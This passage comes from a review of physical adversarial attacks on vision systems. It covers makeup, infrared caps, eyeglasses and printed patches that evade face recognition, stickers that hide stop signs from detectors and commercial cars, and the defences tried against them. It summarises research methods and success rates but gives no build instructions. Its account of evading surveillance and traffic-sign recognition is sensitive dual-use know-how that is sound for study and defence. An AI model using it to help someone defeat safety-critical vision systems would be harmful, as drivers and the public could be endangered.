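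In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) used real makeup. Their method finds the part of the face that most affects identification by a known recogniser, FaceNet, adds ordinary makeup there in a digital photograph, and repeats this until FaceNet no longer identifies the person. A makeup artist then copied the result onto the faces of 20 participants, who walked down a corridor past two cameras. The cameras fed a system running ArcFace, which had not been used to design the makeup. It recognised participants in 1.22% of the frames in which it detected a face, compared with 33.73% when they wore random makeup of similar or greater intensity and 47.57% when they wore none.

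The random makeup control shows that simply covering the face explains only a small part of the effect. Still, the system missed bare faces in more than half of the frames, so it was easier to dodge than a system that recognises people almost every time. The method cannot impersonate anyone, and its precision depends on the makeup artist. The researchers limited themselves to everyday colours and techniques but did not ask observers whether the result looked natural. Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) describe the same gap in the field generally in *Face De-Identification*, a survey of ways to conceal identity in images. They write that even when attacks are designed to be inconspicuous, the claim that they are rests largely on argument and not on measurement.

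Some later attacks used light to alter how a face appears to a camera. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, hid small infrared lamps in the peak of a cap. Many cameras record infrared light as coloured spots. For dodging, the lamps overwhelmed the step that locates the eyes and mouth, which succeeded every time. Yamada's privacy visor had interfered with face detection in much the same way. Impersonation was closer to the eyeglasses, because an optimisation routine searched for positions, sizes and strengths of the spots that would make the wearer's embedding match the target's. It found a workable arrangement for over 70% of pairs in a large digital test. Bystanders cannot see the light, but the wearer needs a battery and must adjust the lamps to match the computed design, and the attack assumes full knowledge of the recogniser. Wei and colleagues describe later attacks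 that cast visible patterns onto the face with a projector, which can change the pattern in real time.

### The eyeglasses as a test for defences

Sharif and colleagues had already tried two defences against their generator. They added pictures of people in ordinary generated glasses to the networks' training data, which made the networks less likely to confuse people because they wore glasses. They also trained a separate network to detect attacks on the VGG recognisers. It classified every test image correctly, but when they trained the generator to fool it as well, all digital dodging attempts still succeeded. The resulting patterns looked somewhat less realistic, with participants in the online study judging 43% of them to be real, compared with 49% of those made without training against the detector.

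Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested more general defences against the 2016 eyeglasses and the stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues. The best known was adversarial training, which looks for the network settings θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

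For each training image x with correct label y, the inner step finds the perturbation δ that most increases the network's error L. The outer step then adjusts the network so that it classifies the altered image correctly. ε limits the change to each pixel, typically to 4 or 8 intensity levels out of 255.

The most eyeglass-resistant version of a network that distinguished ten people got fewer than 40% of images right under strong attacks. It also got fewer than 70% of unaltered images right, compared with about 99% for the original network. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer, did worse, with accuracy below 20% even against relatively weak eyeglass attacks.

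Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for why adversarial training protected poorly against the eyeglasses. Either the networks could not learn to resist the perturbations used in training, or those perturbations were too unlike the eyeglasses. The evidence favoured the second. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 8 levels, an undefended network classified no images correctly, while one of the adversarially trained networks still classified about 76% correctly, so the training had worked against small changes to the whole image. The eyeglasses change less than 7% of the image, but they can change those pixels to any valid colour, and a network trained only on changes of up to 8 levels was not trained on anything similar.

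One proposed defence was to train the network against small rectangles. For each training image, the program slides a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it causes the most error, fills it with the most misleading pattern it can compute, and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. For faces, the rectangle covered about 10% of the image. Real attacks are rarely rectangular, but glasses and stickers also concentrate large changes in a small area.

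Wu and colleagues show the gain against the eyeglasses only as a graph, in which rectangle training does far better than either standard defence. They give exact figures for square patches on faces:

| Share of image covered by the patch | No defence | Whole-image adversarial training | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
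| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

Rectangle training did not reduce accuracy on clean face images, and it worked well until the patch was more than twice the size of the training rectangle. It raised accuracy against the strongest stop-sign attack from 25% to 90.5%. Wu and colleagues simulated all the attacks digitally. They argue that real attacks would do less damage because they must also work from different viewpoints. That is reasonable for the attacks they tested, but they did not test makeup, which spreads fainter changes over more of the face.

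### Attacks on current recognisers

Physical attacks still work on recent models. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a printed patch designed without access to the recogniser's internals. In most of the video frames shown in the paper, a modern recogniser scored the wearer as more similar to unrelated people than to the wearer's own reference picture.

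*Ghost Attack* (2026) adapts Pepper's ghost, a theatre trick that uses a reflection to make an image appear in mid-air. The equipment is built from consumer electronics and sits between the camera and the face, so the attacker doesn't have to wear anything special. The attack had a high success rate against five open-source recognisers. It also evaded software that checks for fake faces, such as masks and printed photographs, and software that looks for blends of two people's faces. The eyeglasses experiment did not include such checks. Having to place equipment in front of the camera probably limits where the attack could be used. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) makes a similar criticism of recent physical attacks in general, which it says often require fabrication, special equipment or a separate design for each person.

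The eyeglasses remain a standard reference in this literature. Wei and colleagues credit them with establishing "the foundational paradigm" for physical attacks on face recognition, and *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) still lists them among the more sophisticated attacks. These citations are weaker evidence of continued use than the direct tests by Wu's group in 2019 and Yin's in 2021, and they don't show whether researchers still run the 2016 attack as a baseline.

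## Do these attacks threaten deployed vision systems?

Most physical attacks have succeeded on models that the researchers ran themselves. Attackers usually cannot inspect the model in a deployed system, and the system may combine many video frames before it acts. Researchers disagree about how much protection these obstacles give.

### Press coverage in 2016 and 2018

Journalists often presented the eyeglasses as a threat to systems that nobody had tested. The Next Web published *Facial recognition still can’t beat a 22 cent pair of sunglasses* (2016), and Vice's Motherboard told readers that they could now avoid facial recognition. Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face* (2016), a reprint of a Quartz story, reported that the frames had fooled "commercial-grade" software with success rates of up to 100%, and that software Alibaba used for payments had performed no better.

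This combined results from the worn frames with those from an entirely digital test on the commercial service Face++. Nextgov and Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition* both explained that the Face++ test was digital and warned that the success rate could be lower in the real world. Identity Week wrongly attributed the worn frames' success rates of around 90% to Face++. Perala (2016) was more cautious, pointing out that a human border guard would not mistake a man in "goofy glasses" for Milla Jovovich. Perala therefore saw the frames as a problem mainly for fully automated systems that rely on face recognition alone.

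The follow-up paper included eyeglass designs that were each meant to work for many wearers. The researchers tested these only on digital images, because physical tests would have needed more people than they could manage, and none of the paper's tests involved an airport's system. The paper still led to bolder claims. Vice's *AI-Fooling Glasses Could Be Good Enough to Trick Facial Recognition at Airports* reported that 90% of the population could use one of five pairs.

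Vice did mention that the attack was white-box, meaning that it requires access to the model, which travellers are unlikely to have at an airport. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) tested whether successful dodging images also fooled a network with a different design. Images that had fooled the VGG networks also fooled OpenFace 44% to 52% of the time, but only 20% to 28% of those that had fooled OpenFace worked on the VGG networks.

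The researchers still took the risk seriously enough to contact the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers design inconspicuous eyeglasses that trick facial recognition systems*, they recommended that passengers take off glasses, hats and possibly jewellery for identity checks. This would stop the eyeglasses attack with little inconvenience, but it wouldn't work for street cameras, which film people who haven't been asked to take off their glasses.

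### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017, researchers began to disagree about whether altered road signs could reliably fool vision systems. Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois printed altered stop signs and simulated a car driving past them. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they concluded that physical attacks on a detector were ineffective, probably because the distance to the sign kept changing. Eykholt's group then reported that its stickers worked from many distances and angles, but it had tested them on classifiers that received cropped pictures of the sign, not on detectors.

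In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) responded by running two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the other group's photographs and videos. Both found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues published no detection rates because they considered the result too clear to need statistics.

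Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a classifier was a poor stand-in for a car's vision system. Cropping a picture tightly around the sign and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle. The classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so changing a few pixels could have a large effect. A detector must draw its own box around the sign and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern must still work when the box is off-centre. The detector can also use the sign's surroundings. Since few applications need to label cropped road signs, Lu and colleagues saw no particular threat in an attack on a classifier alone.

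However, as Lu and colleagues acknowledged, Eykholt's group had not aimed the original attack at detectors. The test therefore shows that these stickers did not transfer to detectors, but not whether stickers designed for a detector would work. Lu and colleagues claimed only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, provided that evidence. Their target, YOLO v2, divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, so the attack had to keep the stop-sign score low in all 1,805 boxes. They did this by minimising the highest score:

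$$J_d(x)=\max_{s,b}P(s,b,\text{stop sign})$$

Here x is the scene, s is a cell and b is one of its boxes. If the highest score falls below the detector's threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during the optimisation, because their first patterns failed when the sign changed position. Their original penalty on the size of the perturbation produced pixelated patterns that worked less well at a distance, so they replaced it with total variation (TV), the smoothness term in the eyeglasses attack.

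The researchers tested a pair of rectangular stickers and a poster that covered the whole sign. The table shows the share of video frames in which each detector missed the sign. The researchers designed the patterns for YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN results measure how well the attacks transfer to a model they weren't designed for.

| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
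| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

A printed pattern could fool a detector, though less reliably outdoors and on an unfamiliar model. In outdoor footage that started only 30 feet from the sign, YOLO v2 still detected the poster-covered sign in 59 of 215 frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a real car to act on the majority of its predictions rather than on a few frames. But they tested the detector on its own and left open whether the attack would work on a car's complete control system.

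### Tests on commercial products

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first paper to report a successful attack on a commercial system. Without knowing the system's internals, the researchers altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, because a result from one car may not apply to others. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign. They recreated three published attacks that hide signs, including the one by Eykholt's group, and designed a version of each on two publicly available detectors, which brought the total to 30 combinations. They drove towards the sign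 three times for each combination, at 5 mph on a rooftop car park.

The attack worked all three times in two of the 30 combinations and never worked in the other 28. The success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car. One used the method from Eykholt's group, which had the lowest published transfer rate of the three, at 18.9%. The attack with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had previously used it to fool a commercial vehicle.

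Wang and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was a feature they called *spatial memorization*. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. When the researchers applied this stricter test to earlier attacks, some with published success rates of about 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the model.

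Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car they fooled had it. Poor transfer to unfamiliar models probably also matters. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems optimistic, because the figure counts all sales by five brands and the researchers tested only one car model from each of four.

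There appears to be no comparable study of commercial face recognition from 2025 or 2026. In 2021, Yin's group tested printed makeup against services from Face++ and Microsoft, but those services may have changed since. In a more recent test, reported in 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*, a person wearing ordinary-looking glasses with an infrared-reflecting coating could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID. The coating blocks light that the phone's camera needs, so the test is not evidence about printed patterns. It would probably not help against cameras that use only visible light.

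### How often an attack has to work

In a 2019 lecture subtitled *Curiosity, Benefit, or Threat?*, Bauer makes a similar point about face recognition: how much an attack matters may depend on where it is used. Bauer's example is a pattern that fools a recogniser in 90% of video frames. It would always defeat a laptop's face login but would never keep someone from being recognised at a political protest. Bauer calls this an "unhappy speculation" about whether the technique could protect people's privacy.

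The difference is that an intruder needs one success and a protester needs an unbroken run of them. If an attack works in each frame with probability p, and the n frames are independent, then

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^n,\qquad P(\text{success every time})=p^n$$

If an attack has a 90% chance of fooling the system each time, independently of the other times, an intruder who gets three login attempts has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of succeeding at least once. A protester who appears in 100 frames has about a 0.003% chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of escaping recognition in all of them.

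These figures are only illustrative, because real frames are correlated. Neighbouring frames share the same light and almost the same head position, so a pattern that fails in one will often fail in the next. If the pattern either worked in every frame or failed in every frame, the intruder and the protester would each have a 90% chance. Real conditions lie between that case and fully independent frames, but someone who walks around for an hour will probably face a camera at an unfavourable angle at some point. A system that raises an alarm only after several matches would also be easier to escape than one that acts on the first.

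The laptop example also assumes that the pattern works on that laptop's software and produces a confident enough match. In Sharif and colleagues' follow-up eyeglasses experiments, more than 20% of frames passed a strict confidence threshold in eight of the 12 impersonations, and none passed in the other four. If one frame in five passes and the attempts are independent, an intruder has about an 89% chance of getting in within ten attempts. An intruder with one of the four weaker disguises would probably never get in.

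The same calculation applies to road signs. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and an attack works half the time. The attack would have a 0.1% chance of hiding a real sign all ten times, but a 99.9% chance of making a fake sign register at least once. Wang and colleagues prove that, when cars remember what they detect, hiding a sign is never easier than making a false one appear. They tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so their low success rate is not evidence that fake signs would usually fail.

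### People who rely on the patterns

A failed attack can also harm the person who uses it. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing and eyewear meant to defeat recognition. Several team members had heard from advocates who wanted to use such techniques in high-risk situations. VentureBeat's report on the work said that failure in some of those situations could lead to imprisonment.

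The review found little evidence that anyone could rely on the attacks. Two of the papers reported tests on only one person, and the largest physical test had ten participants. Researchers often tested the designs on themselves or their colleagues, so it is unclear whether skin colour, height, weight or the way someone wears a garment affects the result. Albert and colleagues want researchers to include people who are especially likely to be under surveillance, such as Black and transgender people, and to test in more varied places. They acknowledge that stronger attacks could also help people evade law enforcement.

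The follow-up eyeglasses paper, with three wearers, was among the seven and was the only one to report the age, gender and race of the people who tested the design. Albert and colleagues write that none of the studies discussed consent procedures or formal approval. This is not quite right for the eyeglasses, because Carnegie Mellon's ethics board had approved the online study of how the frames looked. The paper mentions no such approval for the physical tests, in which the researchers were the subjects. The main objection still holds, because tests on three people in one room are too limited to show whether the glasses would work for a protester.

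Companies now sell clothing that is supposed to confuse face recognition. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Schneier (2026) worries that it is mostly "security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them, and sees no reason to trust such products without serious testing. Even a successful test could become outdated when the operator updates the software. Results from switching models support this concern. Xu's T-shirts rarely fooled a detector they had not been designed for, and the eyeglasses lost nearly half or more of their successes. A software update may change a model less than switching to a different one would, but the wearer has no way to know.

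Adversarial clothing can serve as a protest even if it doesn't fool a vision system. A commentator whom Schneier quotes calls it "a visible sign of resistance" while agreeing that the products are untested. A buyer who wants to make a statement loses little if the pattern fails, unlike one who is trying to hide.

None of these papers or news reports documents anyone using a printed adversarial pattern to defeat a deployed system outside a test. The requests that Albert's team received show demand but not use. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful disguise might look like an ordinary recognition error, a form of deniability that the eyeglasses team had wanted.

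### Why low success rates may not be reassuring

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that if people can benefit from making a system fail, some of them will try, and that ordinary testing may miss the weakness they find. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in a billion cases, but an attacker looks for such faults deliberately.

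An average success rate can therefore understate the danger. Wang's 6.67% is the success rate for an attacker who picks one of the 30 combinations at random. Someone who could practise on the vulnerable car might find the two that worked and use only those. The evidence that those two work reliably is thin, since each was tested in only three runs, in bright sunlight and at low speed, but it was enough for Wang's group to report the problem to the manufacturer.

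Surveillance systems also have more parts than the models in most experiments. After a detector finds a person, a tracker links the detections across frames, and some systems combine ordinary cameras with thermal ones. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that researchers should therefore test the whole pipeline over time. An attack can be less serious than it looks if the system recovers someone's identity after missing them in a few frames. But if a pattern causes the tracker to attach the wrong identity to someone, the error may last long after the frame in which it began. Bauer had raised a related possibility in 2019, that people under surveillance might make themselves "appear" in many places at once to evade pursuit.

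Attackers are adapting to these systems too. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe clothing from 2026 that targets visible-light and thermal cameras together. The wearer can activate it when needed, so a test before it is activated could miss the threat. They also find that a defence that works for one sensor or type of pattern often fails for another.

They propose testing attacks in five stages: digital images, physical trials in a laboratory, changes in distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. Most papers cover only the early stages. The eyeglasses researchers completed the first two and later varied head angle and lighting, but they kept the distance fixed and scored each frame separately. Their experiments therefore cannot show whether a surveillance system would lose track of the wearer.
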